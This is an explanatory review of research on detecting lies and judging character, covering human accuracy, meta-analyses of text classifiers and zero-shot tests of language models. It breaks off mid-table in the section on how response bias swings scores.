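# How well can AI systems detect lies and judge character from text, voice and behaviour?

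## What would it mean for a machine to detect a lie or judge character, and how well do people do it?

Automated lie detection and character assessment are attempts to infer something hidden about a person from observable evidence, such as their words, voice, facial movements or past conduct. The best-known older device is the polygraph, which records pulse, breathing and sweating. Newer systems are learned, meaning that their makers fit a statistical model to many examples instead of writing rules. Psychologists have tested how well people make the same inferences unaided since the 1940s, and that research supplies the benchmark a machine has to beat and most of the vocabulary.

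A model can find a pattern that separates lies from truths in one set of statements and still fail with a new speaker. A high score on one dataset therefore does not guarantee that the model can detect deception or judge character in other people.

### What there is to detect

Deception is a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. A lie is deception by a false statement. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car says something false without meaning to deceive anyone, so a fact-checking system that flags the error has detected a false statement, not a lie. People can also say what they do not believe without lying. *Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026) gives the example of people who argue against their own opinion because an interviewer has asked them to play devil's advocate. They are telling the truth because they do not pretend to hold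 the view they argue for.

Intent to deceive depends on what the speaker believes, which cameras and microphones cannot record. They record cues, observable features such as the amount of detail or the pitch of the voice that may differ between lies and truths. Many cues are at best signs of a passing state, such as stress or mental effort. In *Nonverbal cues to deception*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) measured such states in both liars and truth-tellers, using a mock crime with 50 Chinese adults. Half of them took 200 yuan from a wallet and then denied it to an interviewer in a police uniform. The other half had played poker in the room where the money supposedly vanished, and truthfully denied the theft. Afterwards everyone rated how nervous, guilty and anxious they had felt and how hard they had had to think. The liars reported stronger emotion and more effort on average, but the innocent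 participants also faced a uniformed interviewer and the same accusation, so even a perfect measure of nervousness would have detected it in both groups.

This confusion harms honest people. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) found that speakers with a strong motive to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying. Judges watching silent video classed 54% of speakers with no special motive as truthful, but only 47% of motivated speakers.

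A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. The standard model in personality psychology, the Big Five, describes people by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In ordinary use, character means the morally important traits, such as honesty or dependability. A single statement is not enough to judge whether someone is honest, since most people tell some lies and a habitual liar also says many true things.

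Lies and traits also differ in their ground truth, the independent record against which researchers score a system. In the mock crime, the experimenters knew who had taken the money because they had told those participants to take it. Researchers cannot assign someone a trait such as conscientiousness in this way, so they rely on questionnaires, ratings by acquaintances or records of conduct. A system that "predicts personality" usually predicts one of these measures.

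### The human baseline

Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 people judged 16 speakers, each of whom made one statement lasting just under a minute, and half of the statements were lies. The judges did not know the speakers and had no training or device to help them. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

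Average accuracy varies little between studies. Among 292 groups of participants, the best averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but these extremes came from small samples. After Bond and DePaulo removed the variation due to small samples, studies typically differed by about 4.5 percentage points. In 20 comparisons, experts such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than lay people who saw the same statements. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, likewise found across 108 studies that neither confidence nor experience was significantly related to accuracy.

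People detect lies slightly better when they can hear the speaker. Judges who saw only silent video scored 50.5%, those who heard only the voice 53%, and those who had both 54%. Written transcripts worked about as well as sound. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) had 246 people read, hear or watch accounts of unpleasant personal experiences, some of them invented. The researchers expected the group that watched to do worst, but found no significant difference between the three groups.

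The 54% figure averages two different rates. Judges recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they called about 56% of all statements true. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias, and the opposite tendency, calling statements false more often than they are, lie bias. Researchers have proposed several explanations for truth bias, which could all be partly right. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, argues in his truth-default theory that people assume honesty by default when they communicate. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because it implies that the speaker is a liar, which is a serious charge. In their data, people judged 65% of statements true when they were themselves talking with the speaker, and about 55% when they watched the speaker talk with someone else. *The Source of the Truth Bias*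 reports four experiments in which the bias reflected whether a statement seemed internally consistent. Laboratory studies may understate the bias, because asking people whether a statement is true or a lie raises a doubt they might never have in daily life.

The bias is not clearly a fault, either. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the same judges would be right about 60% of the time if almost nobody lied and about 48% of the time if almost everybody did. The base rate, meaning the share of statements that are deceptive, changes the score even when the judges' skill stays the same.

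### Weak cues or wrong cues?

DePaulo and colleagues (2003) combined 120 studies of 158 possible cues to lying. Nearly three quarters of the cues had no relation to deception, as Bogaard and colleagues summarise the result, and most of the rest had a weak one. Liars gave somewhat fewer details, told slightly less plausible stories and spoke at a higher pitch. Gaze aversion was not a valid sign of lying, yet in a survey that *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) discusses, gaze was the sign people reported most often in 51 of 58 countries.

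Two explanations of human failure follow from this. Either people attend to the wrong cues, or the right ones carry too little information. Hartwig and Bond tested one against the other with the lens model, a scheme by the psychologist Egon Brunswik that splits a judge's accuracy into three factors. All three are correlations, on which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. First, how well does a statistical formula that combines the cues predict who is really lying? The answer was 0.36. How well do such cues predict whom the judges will call a liar? Here it was 0.63. The third factor is the match between the two sets of predictions, 0.93. Multiplied together they give the accuracy of human judges:

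0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first factor is the smallest, which suggests that weak cues limit accuracy more than bad judgment does. If judges weighed the cues ideally and with perfect consistency, the last two factors would become 1, but accuracy would still reach only 0.36. If the cues to deception were instead as clear as those in other fields of judgment, where the first factor averages 0.80, the same fallible judges would score about 0.47.

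Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other figures, assuming that the errors of the two kinds of prediction are unrelated. If those errors are as closely related as they are in other research on judgment, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still high.

Judges use roughly the right cues but name the wrong ones, so people's accounts of their own method are apparently inaccurate. Eye contact was only slightly related to whom judges disbelieved (a correlation of −0.15). A lack of detail was more strongly related, and lies do contain less detail. In a study by Bogaard and colleagues, participants recognised just two of ten diagnostic verbal cues when asked. Those with more correct beliefs gave slightly higher credibility ratings to true statements, but they were no better at judging lies.

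Other experiments give some support to the view that people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh coded more than 1,100 utterances from a game in which players could lie at will. Listeners reacted within a few hundred milliseconds to familiar signs of lying, such as pauses and shifts of gaze, but speakers produced those signs more often when telling the truth, possibly because liars suppress the behaviour they expect others to look for. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which people performed at chance when free to use any cue, but consistently above chance when told to judge only how detailed a statement was.

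The gains from this rule are real but moderate. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* reports that judges in one study were correct 58.9% of the time with one cue and 54.3% with four. In another study, the figures were 66.4% and 59.1%. The evidence from the first comparison is weak, since the data were only about two and a half times as probable if the rule helped as if it did not. The lens model allows for such gains, because judges who stick to one good cue are more consistent, but it also limits them to a small size.

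Even that ceiling may be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, a simulation study, argues that publication bias and small samples have greatly inflated many published cue effects. The evidence is also culturally narrow. Li and colleagues count 117 of the 120 studies in the 2003 meta-analysis as Western.

The 0.36 matters most for machines because a formula produced it. A learned system that uses the same cues has equally little information to work with. To do much better, it has to find differences that human coders never measured, or combine the known ones in ways a simple formula cannot.

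### Three ways to use a learned system

A trained classifier starts from labelled examples. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) took 4,542 statements recorded as truthful or deceptive and adjusted a language model until its outputs matched those labels. The model then correctly classified 78% of 505 statements that were not in its training data. The average for thousands of such text models is 74.4%, according to a meta-analysis they cite. The model receives only texts and labels, with no definition of a lie, so it can use any feature that separates the two groups.

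In a zero-shot judgment, the user gives a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, a statement but no examples, and asks whether the speaker is lying. The answer depends on what the model learned in its general training, which includes a lot of folklore about liars. It may also change with the wording of the question.

The third method, a probe, uses a language model's internal activations instead of its written answer. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing a text. A researcher records them for many labelled statements and fits a simple classifier to predict the labels. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that correlates with the labels, which could reflect deception or the topic or style of the statements.

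### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. It doesn't distinguish missed lies from truths mistaken for lies, so researchers also report sensitivity and specificity. When lies are the target, sensitivity is the share of lies that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of truths that the judge recognises as truths. Given 100 lies and 100 truths, the average person in Bond and DePaulo's data catches 47 of the lies and recognises 61 of the truths, which is 108 correct verdicts out of 200, or 54% accuracy.

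If 90 out of 100 statements are true, a detector that labels every statement "true" is 90% accurate but never catches a lie.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy with 50 lies in 100 | Accuracy with 10 lies in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47% | 61% | 54% | 60% |
| Always "true" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Always "lie" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 10% |

An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate beside it, least of all in screening, where lies may be rare.

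Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a statement counts as a lie. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also mislabels more true statements as lies. Human judges show the same trade-off. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people misjudged more truths in the studies where they caught more lies.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores separate lies from truths without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie receives a higher lie score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three truths score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

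A classifier with a good AUC can still give bad verdicts. Pfründer and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.86. When a language model rewrote statements to make lies look true and truths look false, the AUC fell only to 0.77, but the classifier caught just 9% of the lies. It still ranked most of the lies below most of the truths in apparent honesty, but nearly all the lies scored above the threshold for being judged true.

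### Correlations as hit rates

Personality research mostly reports correlations because traits are a matter of degree. A correlation such as r = 0.3 is hard to picture, but if scores are normally distributed, it converts exactly into the chance of placing someone on the correct side of the median. That chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

The rule comes from geometry. We can draw two normally distributed scores with correlation r as two directions in a plane, separated by an angle whose cosine is r. Each person is a random point in that plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The probability that a person's two scores fall on opposite sides of their medians is the angle between the directions divided by π. Otherwise, the scores agree. At r = 0, the directions are at right angles, so the scores agree 50% of the time.

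| Correlation | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

A system whose extraversion scores correlate 0.3 with a questionnaire will correctly sort people into "more extraverted than most" and "less extraverted than most" six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

The rule does not apply to verdicts of "lie" or "truth", which have only two values. The 0.21 in the lens equation also overstates how closely a single verdict tracks the truth. If someone catches 47% of lies and wrongly accuses 39% of truth-tellers, their verdicts correlate only about 0.08 with the facts. The 0.21 is larger because Bond and DePaulo scaled the difference between lies and truths by how much judges vary.

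### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Li and colleagues had two assistants independently count behaviours in the same videos. Their counts correlated 0.96 for blinks but only 0.56 for hand and finger movements, and the researchers dropped the movement cue. Low reliability also reduces the correlations observed between measures. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, a true correlation of 0.5 between the things they measure will appear as about 0.36.

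Validity is how far a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Li and colleagues report that touching one's own body or face and looking away for longer separated liars from truth-tellers. The assistants agreed somewhat less on these cues than on blinking, which was not among the cues reported to separate the two groups. A system can likewise give the same face the same honesty score every time without measuring anything beyond the face itself.

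According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that verdicts depended more on the speaker than on the judge, and that people believed credible-looking liars more often than truth-tellers who looked less credible. Judges who share an impression of a speaker will agree with one another, and a model trained on their ratings can reproduce that impression accurately without getting any better at telling whether the speaker is honest.

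To test whether a measure is valid, researchers check whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, differs from measures of other things, and predicts outcomes. A conscientiousness score, for example, should agree with what colleagues say about the person, should not rise merely because the person is talkative, and should predict outcomes such as missed deadlines.

The hardest test for lie detection is transfer, meaning performance on a new topic, setting, language or population. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues found that a raised eyebrow, a smile, a low word count and tentative phrases such as "maybe" together predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy in emotional public appeals. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that these findings did not carry over when she applied them to new cases.

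## How accurately can trained classifiers tell true statements from false ones in text?

To build a text classifier for deception, researchers collect statements labelled true or false, turn each one into numbers, fit a model that predicts the labels from the numbers, and test it on other statements. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports on such classifiers and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4%, 20 points above the average Bond and DePaulo calculated for human judges. But the people and the classifiers mostly judged different statements, and the classifiers' average depends heavily on how researchers carried out each step.

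### From statements to a tested model

Researchers typically tell people to lie or to be honest, and label each text accordingly. For *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues collected 568 texts from 287 students this way. In three of their five studies, students gave their real opinion on abortion and also argued the opposite as if they believed it, in varying order. In another, they pretended to dislike their friends and to like people they disliked. In the last, half the students took a dollar bill from a book, and all of the students denied taking it. Other researchers collect statements that people made for their own reasons, such as reviews or testimony, and then have to work out which were lies.

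The oldest common way of turning text into numbers is to count words by category. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program by Pennebaker and colleagues, does this by looking up each word in a dictionary. The version that Newman and colleagues used had more than 2,000 words in 72 categories, such as first-person pronouns or negative emotion, and reported the percentage of a text's words that fell in each. It ignores context, so "not angry" counts as anger. Newman and colleagues excluded categories that reflected subject matter, such as death and religion, because they wanted a profile of lying that did not depend on the topic.

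A simpler method counts how often each word or short phrase occurs. These counts reflect the subject matter, so a classifier can treat a place name as evidence of lying if it is more common in the lies. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word or text, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings are less transparent than word counts because no single number in the list has a plain interpretation.

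Many kinds of model can then learn from these numbers. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model such as Google's BERT by training it further on labelled statements. The model takes raw text, so researchers don't have to choose features by hand.

Many older studies tested their models poorly. A model with enough adjustable weights will fit chance patterns in a small dataset, so its accuracy on that dataset will look too good. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, found that 81% of recent studies in legal psychology that reported accuracy had only looked for the best separation of lies and truths within one dataset. Their simulations showed that this procedure can make a useless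 tool look valid. The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. A harder test uses a different dataset.

Newman and colleagues used a version of the harder test, fitting a model to four of their five studies and applying it to the one left out, for each study in turn. Accuracy was 59%, 59% and 67% on the three abortion studies, but no better than guessing on the descriptions of friends (53%) and the mock theft (48%).

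### A worked example

Newman and colleagues also fitted one equation to all five studies together, and it classified 61% of those same texts correctly. The equation uses five word categories. Three count towards truth: first-person singular pronouns such as "I", third-person pronouns such as "she", and "exclusive" words such as "but" and "without", which mark a distinction. Negative emotion words and verbs of motion count towards a lie.

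Here are two invented statements about the same evening. Each has 25 words, so one word makes up 4% of the text.

- Invented true statement: "I was at home because my sister had the flu. She wanted soup, but the shop was shut, so I made her toast without butter."
- Invented false statement: "I walked to the cinema and met a friend. The film was horrible, so we went to a bar and drove home, angry and late."

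For each category, we take the statement's percentage, subtract the average in Newman and colleagues' texts, divide by the typical spread between texts, and multiply by the weight. The weights and averages are real, but we invented the spread of 4 percentage points, which we use for every category. We start the sum from zero. For example, exclusive words make up 8% of the true statement and averaged 4.72% in their texts, so they add (8 − 4.72) / 4 × 0.419, or 0.34 points, to the statement's score.

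| Word category | Weight | True: share of words | True: points | False: share of words | False: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 0.260 | 12% | +0.52 | 4% | 0.00 |
| "She", "they", "her" | 0.250 | 8% | +0.25 | 0% | −0.25 |
| Exclusive words | 0.419 | 8% | +0.34 | 0% | −0.49 |
| Negative emotion | −0.217 | 0% | +0.08 | 8% | −0.36 |
| Motion verbs | −0.259 | 0% | +0.07 | 12% | −0.71 |
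| Sum | | | +1.26 | | −1.81 |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) converts a sum s into a probability of truth, giving 78% for the first statement and 14% for the second. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier labels both correctly. But the calculation includes no information about what happened that evening, so someone who really did walk to the cinema and hate the film, and wrote the same statement, would also score 14%.

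### Why should liars use different words?

Newman and colleagues had reasons to expect most of these differences. Inventing a story takes mental effort, which researchers call cognitive load. A liar who is busy making up events may have little attention left for describing what did not happen, and so may use fewer exclusive words. Plain actions such as "I walked home" are easy to string together. Liars may also avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie, and guilt may lead them to use more negative words.

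Another theory assumes that lies resemble imagined memories. It builds on the work of the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, who argued in 1981 that people can tell their memories of real events from imagined ones by their qualities, a process called reality monitoring. The review *Verbal Lie Detection* explains that real memories come through the senses, so they tend to contain sights and sounds, places, and the order of events. Imagined ones contain more reasoning, such as "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night". *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* notes that reality monitoring and the cognitive load account both predict that true statements are richer in detail.

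A third approach is to examine whether the details in a statement can be checked. Liars know that a convincing story needs specifics, but they also know that an investigator may check them. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen at the time of a burglary with one who says she was on the number 25 bus. In the experiments it reviews, liars gave fewer checkable details than truth-tellers but about as many uncheckable ones.

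These theories get some support, but the effects are small. *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues, combined 79 computer-coded cues from 44 studies. Liars showed more signs of cognitive load, used more negative emotion words and fewer words about the senses, and distanced themselves more from events. They were not more uncertain than truth-tellers. They referred less often to mental processes, which conflicts with reality monitoring, a theory that links reasoning to imagined events.

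The same cue can point in opposite directions in different studies. Newman and colleagues cite 12 earlier estimates of the difference between liars' and truth-tellers' use of self-references. The estimates averaged almost exactly zero but ranged from −0.91 to +0.86 standard deviations. In their own study, liars used fewer words like "she" and "they", although earlier studies had found that liars used more. They suggest that the topic, abortion, was responsible, because people cannot discuss it without mentioning women. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, review evidence that liars say "I" less in individualistic cultures but more in collectivistic ones.

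The cues may also be missing where they would be most useful. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* (Miller, Chu and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with 76 US Army trainees, some of whom had orders to sabotage a team exercise and lie about it. Of 41 features based on word types, two differed between liars and truth-tellers at the usual 5% significance level. Chance alone would produce about two, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With so few trainees, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

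### How weak cues add up

Loconte and colleagues convert a cue's effect size, g, into classification accuracy with the formula Φ(g/2). The effect size is the difference between liars' and truth-tellers' average scores on the cue, measured in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold is halfway between their averages, and Φ(g/2) is the share of each group it classifies correctly. The average effect in the 2015 meta-analysis, g = 0.26, corresponds to 55.2% accuracy, and the effect for verifiable detail, g = 0.49, corresponds to 59.7%.

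To reach 74.4% accuracy, g would have to be about 1.31. Combining cues could in principle produce a gap that large, because the gap grows with the square root of the number of cues if they are equally strong and unrelated. About 25 such cues of g = 0.26 would be enough. But real cues overlap a great deal, since a statement with few details is also likely to be short and contain few names. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which combined cues reached up to 67.9% accuracy. They speculate that trained classifiers do better partly because they combine the cues more effectively.

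### What 6,136 models achieved

The 289 reports described 6,136 models. Loconte and colleagues could pool 3,653 of them, from 161 reports and 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for equal numbers of lies and truths. It rose to 83.6% when either lies or truths made up 90% of a dataset, but a model could get 90% there by always giving the more common answer.

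The narrow interval applies only to the average, and a new classifier could score well outside it. Results varied widely, and sampling error explained less than 1% of the variation. If the reported variances are accurate and results are normally distributed on the scale used for the analysis, classifiers in about two thirds of new studies on new datasets would score between 54% and 88%.

Loconte and colleagues then compared the choices researchers had made. Each figure below is the accuracy their statistical model predicts for one option, averaged over the other choices. Most exceed 74.4% because they also average over datasets with unequal numbers of true and false statements, so the differences within each group are more informative than the figures themselves.

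| Choice | Option | Reports | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text as numbers | Word categories and other linguistic features | 72 | 78.0% |
| | Word frequencies | 77 | 81.1% |
| | Topics | 2 | 79.4% |
| | Embeddings | 70 | 79.5% |
| | Combinations | 52 | 81.9% |
| Model | Statistical models such as logistic regression | 116 | 79.9% |
| | Ensembles, which combine several models | 54 | 80.4% |
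| | Neural networks | 70 | 80.2% |
| | Transformer-based models such as BERT | 31 | 83.4% |
| | Large language models | 12 | 78.7% |
| Ground truth | Clear and verifiable | 21 | 82.2% |
| | Clear but not verifiable | 93 | 87.9% |
| | Inferred from plausible evidence | 39 | 77.0% |
| | Inferred from unreliable evidence | 32 | 12.8% |
| Source of statements | Offline experiment | 21 | 62.0% |
| | Offline quasi-experiment | 1 | 77.4% |
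| | Offline, real life | 42 | 75.4% |
| | Online experiment | 26 | 80.5% |
| | Online quasi-experiment | 57 | 84.7% |
| | Online, real life | 33 | 83.1% |
| | Mixed | 6 | 96.5% |
| Test | Cross-validation | 100 | 81.1% |
| | Held-out part of the same dataset | 61 | 81.7% |
| | Different dataset | 30 | 76.4% |

More advanced methods made little difference. Embeddings beat word categories and similar features by 1.5 points. Transformer-based models beat simple statistical ones by 3.5 points, while large language models did 1.2 points worse, probably because most researchers prompted them without training them for the task.

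The origin of the data mattered much more. Models did 18.5 points better on online experiments than on offline ones, possibly because online studies supply more text to learn from. Accuracy on offline experiments was 62.0%, with a confidence interval of 45% to 76%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Most research on human lie detection also uses staged studies of this kind, so the models' 20-point advantage over people may come partly from testing the models on easier material.

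Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or denials of a staged theft. In another 38%, the researchers had told participants to lie or tell the truth but could not check whether each statement was true. People who have to invent a memory often borrow from real ones, and honest accounts may contain small lies. Accuracy was nevertheless 5.7 points higher on these statements than on verifiable ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the instructions may make true and false statements easier to tell apart than they are when people really lie.

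The 12.8% accuracy for unreliable labels makes no sense as a measure of skill, because on a balanced choice between two answers, reversing such a model's verdicts would make them right 87% of the time. Nearly all of these labels came from real-life online data, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the labels from that of the source, and Loconte and colleagues advise caution.

Fewer than 1% of the models were tested only on the data they were trained on, but just 24% were tested on an independent dataset. Accuracy on those datasets was 4.7 points lower on average than in cross-validation. The drop can be far larger in individual cases, and accuracy can fall to the level of guessing when the topic changes.

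Together, these choices explained only 30% of the variation in accuracy. Most of the rest came from differences between datasets that the analysis did not capture, so accuracy depends more on the lies being judged than on the model used.

### Is there a ceiling at 70 to 75%?

Loconte and colleagues think that verbal lie detection has reached a ceiling, because different methods reach similar accuracy. Trained coders can score transcripts by hand, using reality monitoring or Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist of 19 features thought to be more common in true accounts. Both methods are right up to 70% of the time, according to *Cues to deception*. Interviewers who deliberately make lying harder reach 71%, compared with 56% in standard interviews. If hand coding, these interview techniques and machine learning all reach about the same accuracy, the limit may be how much the statements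 reveal. Hartwig and Bond's finding that weak cues limit the accuracy of human judges supports this.

The match between the accuracy of hand coding and the machine average may be partly a coincidence. Studies of manual methods often measured accuracy on the same small dataset they had used to find the best threshold, a practice that Kleinberg and colleagues criticised, so the true figure for hand coding may be lower than 70%.

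The average accuracy of 74.4% is also not an upper limit. Many models scored higher, although some surely did so because of quirks in their data. To show that a limit exists, researchers would need to test increasingly better methods on the same well-verified statements and find that accuracy stops improving. The small differences in accuracy between types of model hint at a limit, but most of these results come from different studies.

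Wrong labels also limit measured accuracy. If 10% of the labels in a balanced dataset are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the wording, a perfect lie detector would score only 90%. One that is right 80% of the time would score 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Label errors could account for some of the apparent ceiling, in which case more accurate labels would raise scores without any improvement in the models.

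The evidence is also narrow. Of the 289 reports, 82% used English data, 42% dealt with fake reviews and 16% with accounts of past events. Almost two thirds studied complete fabrications, but everyday liars more often mix lies into a mostly true story. A quarter of all reports used the same family of hotel review datasets, which has known flaws. Only 12 reports in the pooled analysis used large language models. Loconte and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025 and repeated most of the search in January 2026 to add papers from the rest of 2025, so the average excludes work published in 2026.

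Velutharambath and colleagues doubt that the average measures lie detection. To separate lying from being wrong, they labelled texts by whether the writer believed them. In the later version of their experiment, participants picked a statement they strongly believed, such as "Camels store fat in their hump", and explained why they believed it. They then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite, and could earn a bonus for convincing work. A person who wrongly believed that camels store water there would be honest when arguing for water and deceptive when arguing for fat.

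Velutharambath and colleagues collected 2,803 German and English texts in three rounds. None of the usual linguistic cues had a statistically significant relation to deception. Models trained on these texts did about as well as random guessing when tested on new topics, scoring near 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same kinds of model scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on an existing collection of essays about controversial issues such as abortion. The researchers conclude that earlier successes probably reflect patterns in particular datasets.

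The artificial task does not fully explain this failure. It could be said that the participants were hardly lying, since the researchers had asked them to argue a side, as with Vrij's devil's advocates, and few people would feel guilty about misstating their views on camels. But the writers of the abortion essays had also argued against their own views on request, and the models could tell those essays from sincere ones. A lack of strong feelings about the topic might explain the failure. If so, a classifier's accuracy depends on what people are lying about, and there may be no single ceiling.

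Progress seems to have stalled with the data that researchers currently use. Loconte and colleagues make a similar point, writing that the ceiling is "unlikely to be lifted by current research conventions".

### The case for using computers anyway

Loconte and colleagues answer sceptics by comparing computation with the alternatives, and they regard it as the state of the art in verbal lie detection. Unaided people, including experienced professionals, do little better than chance. Hand coding works better, but it is laborious and researchers have rarely tested it on new cases. A trained classifier can weigh many cues at once, learn from new data and process thousands of statements.

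In direct comparisons on the same statements, classifiers have been more accurate than people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a study of transcripts from interviews with unexpected questions. Lay judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. A model using features based on psychological theory reached 69.4%, and one using features drawn from the data reached 77.3%. In Newman and colleagues' abortion studies, an equation based on word counts classified 67% of 400 statements correctly and a panel of readers 52%, although the researchers had fitted the equation partly to those statements.

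People detect lies poorly, so a classifier can outperform them and still make many errors. At 74.4% accuracy, about one verdict in four is wrong even when lies and truths are equally common. *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, a 2018 study of true and invented weekend plans, reported similar results, with 74% of the lies and 81% of the truths classified correctly. The study included airport passenger screening as a possible use, but according to its discussion, a model needs testing on newly collected data before anyone can know its real performance.

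Loconte and colleagues prefer simple, theory-based models for decisions with serious consequences whenever complex ones bring little gain, because a court or an accused person can examine the reasons for a simple model's verdict. The transcript study suggests that using a simple model can lower accuracy by about eight points, more than their averages imply. Loconte and colleagues also propose a more modest use, in which software counts cues such as sensory details and a person reaches the verdict.

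Some researchers want to improve accuracy by pooling the field's data into one large multilingual collection and training a general model of deception on it. They also suggest that teams publish their plans in advance, freeze the finished model and only then collect the statements to test it on.

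## Can general-purpose language models spot lies without being trained to?

A chatbot's language model writes its reply one word at a time, calculating how likely each possible next word is given the conversation so far. If a user pastes in a statement and asks whether the speaker is lying, the model produces its verdict in the same way. In this zero-shot use, the model relies only on its general training.

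Unlike a trained classifier, a chatbot has no visible threshold for calling a statement a lie. Rewording the question can change its verdict on the same statement, because the question is part of the input. The role the user assigns to it and the kind of statement can also shift the point at which it answers "lie".

### The newest tests

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), the largest recent study of lie detection from text, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3 on 700 statements. These were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony, and two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game. Each model judged every statement 14 times, applying each of seven theories of deception twice, once with passages from the research behind the theory and once without. The models were right in 54.6% of the 39,200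 judgments and called the statement true in 58.3%. Bond and DePaulo's figures for people are similar, at 54% and about 56%.

The models' raw accuracy overstates how well they detected lies. By the study's counts, 416 of the 700 statements were true, so answering "true" every time would have scored 59.4%. With lies and truths weighted equally, the models' accuracy was about 53%. The retrieved passages made no difference to accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than the other three models, but it also called more statements true, which raises accuracy when most statements are true.

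General-purpose models still do poorly when given video and sound. In *DeceptionX*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, on three collections of clips. It scored 62.1% on a game show, 53.4% on a laboratory experiment and 51.9% on people describing someone they liked or disliked. On all three, GPT-4o scored slightly lower, while AffectGPT, a much smaller model built to recognise emotions, scored slightly higher than Gemini, so general ability is apparently not what limits the scores.

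*What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on clips of up to 12 seconds from films and from Werewolf, a game in which some players hide their role. The models had to choose which of six options described how each speaker was handling information. Three options, such as withholding a detail, counted as consistent with truthful communication, and three, such as fabrication or evasion, did not. Qwen3-Omni put 59.4% of the clips in the correct group, but choosing "consistent" every time would have scored 56.1%. InternVL3.5 got exactly the same scores as always choosing "consistent".

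This test was hard, and it measured lie detection imperfectly. The labels came from full scripts and game records that the models never saw, so some clips may not contain enough evidence to tell whether the speaker is lying. The "liars" in the film clips are also actors speaking their lines. But Qwen3-Omni did no better on real testimony, where it was right on 52.9% of 121 courtroom clips. Training it on the film and game clips raised this to 62.0%, which is only 11 more clips.

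Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and they may do better.

### How bias alone can swing the score

On Markowitz and Levine's cheating interviews, a model's accuracy can more than double without the model getting any better at spotting lies. One of the two sets contains 112 interviews, and 18 of the students were lying. The table shows the models' average results under three of the theories, without the retrieved passages. The three are Levine's truth-default theory, the "details and complications" approach, which treats rich, complicated accounts as more honest, and the verifiability approach, which looks for checkable details.

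| Theory in the prompt | Lies caught | Truths recognised | Accuracy on the 112 interviews | Accuracy if half were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
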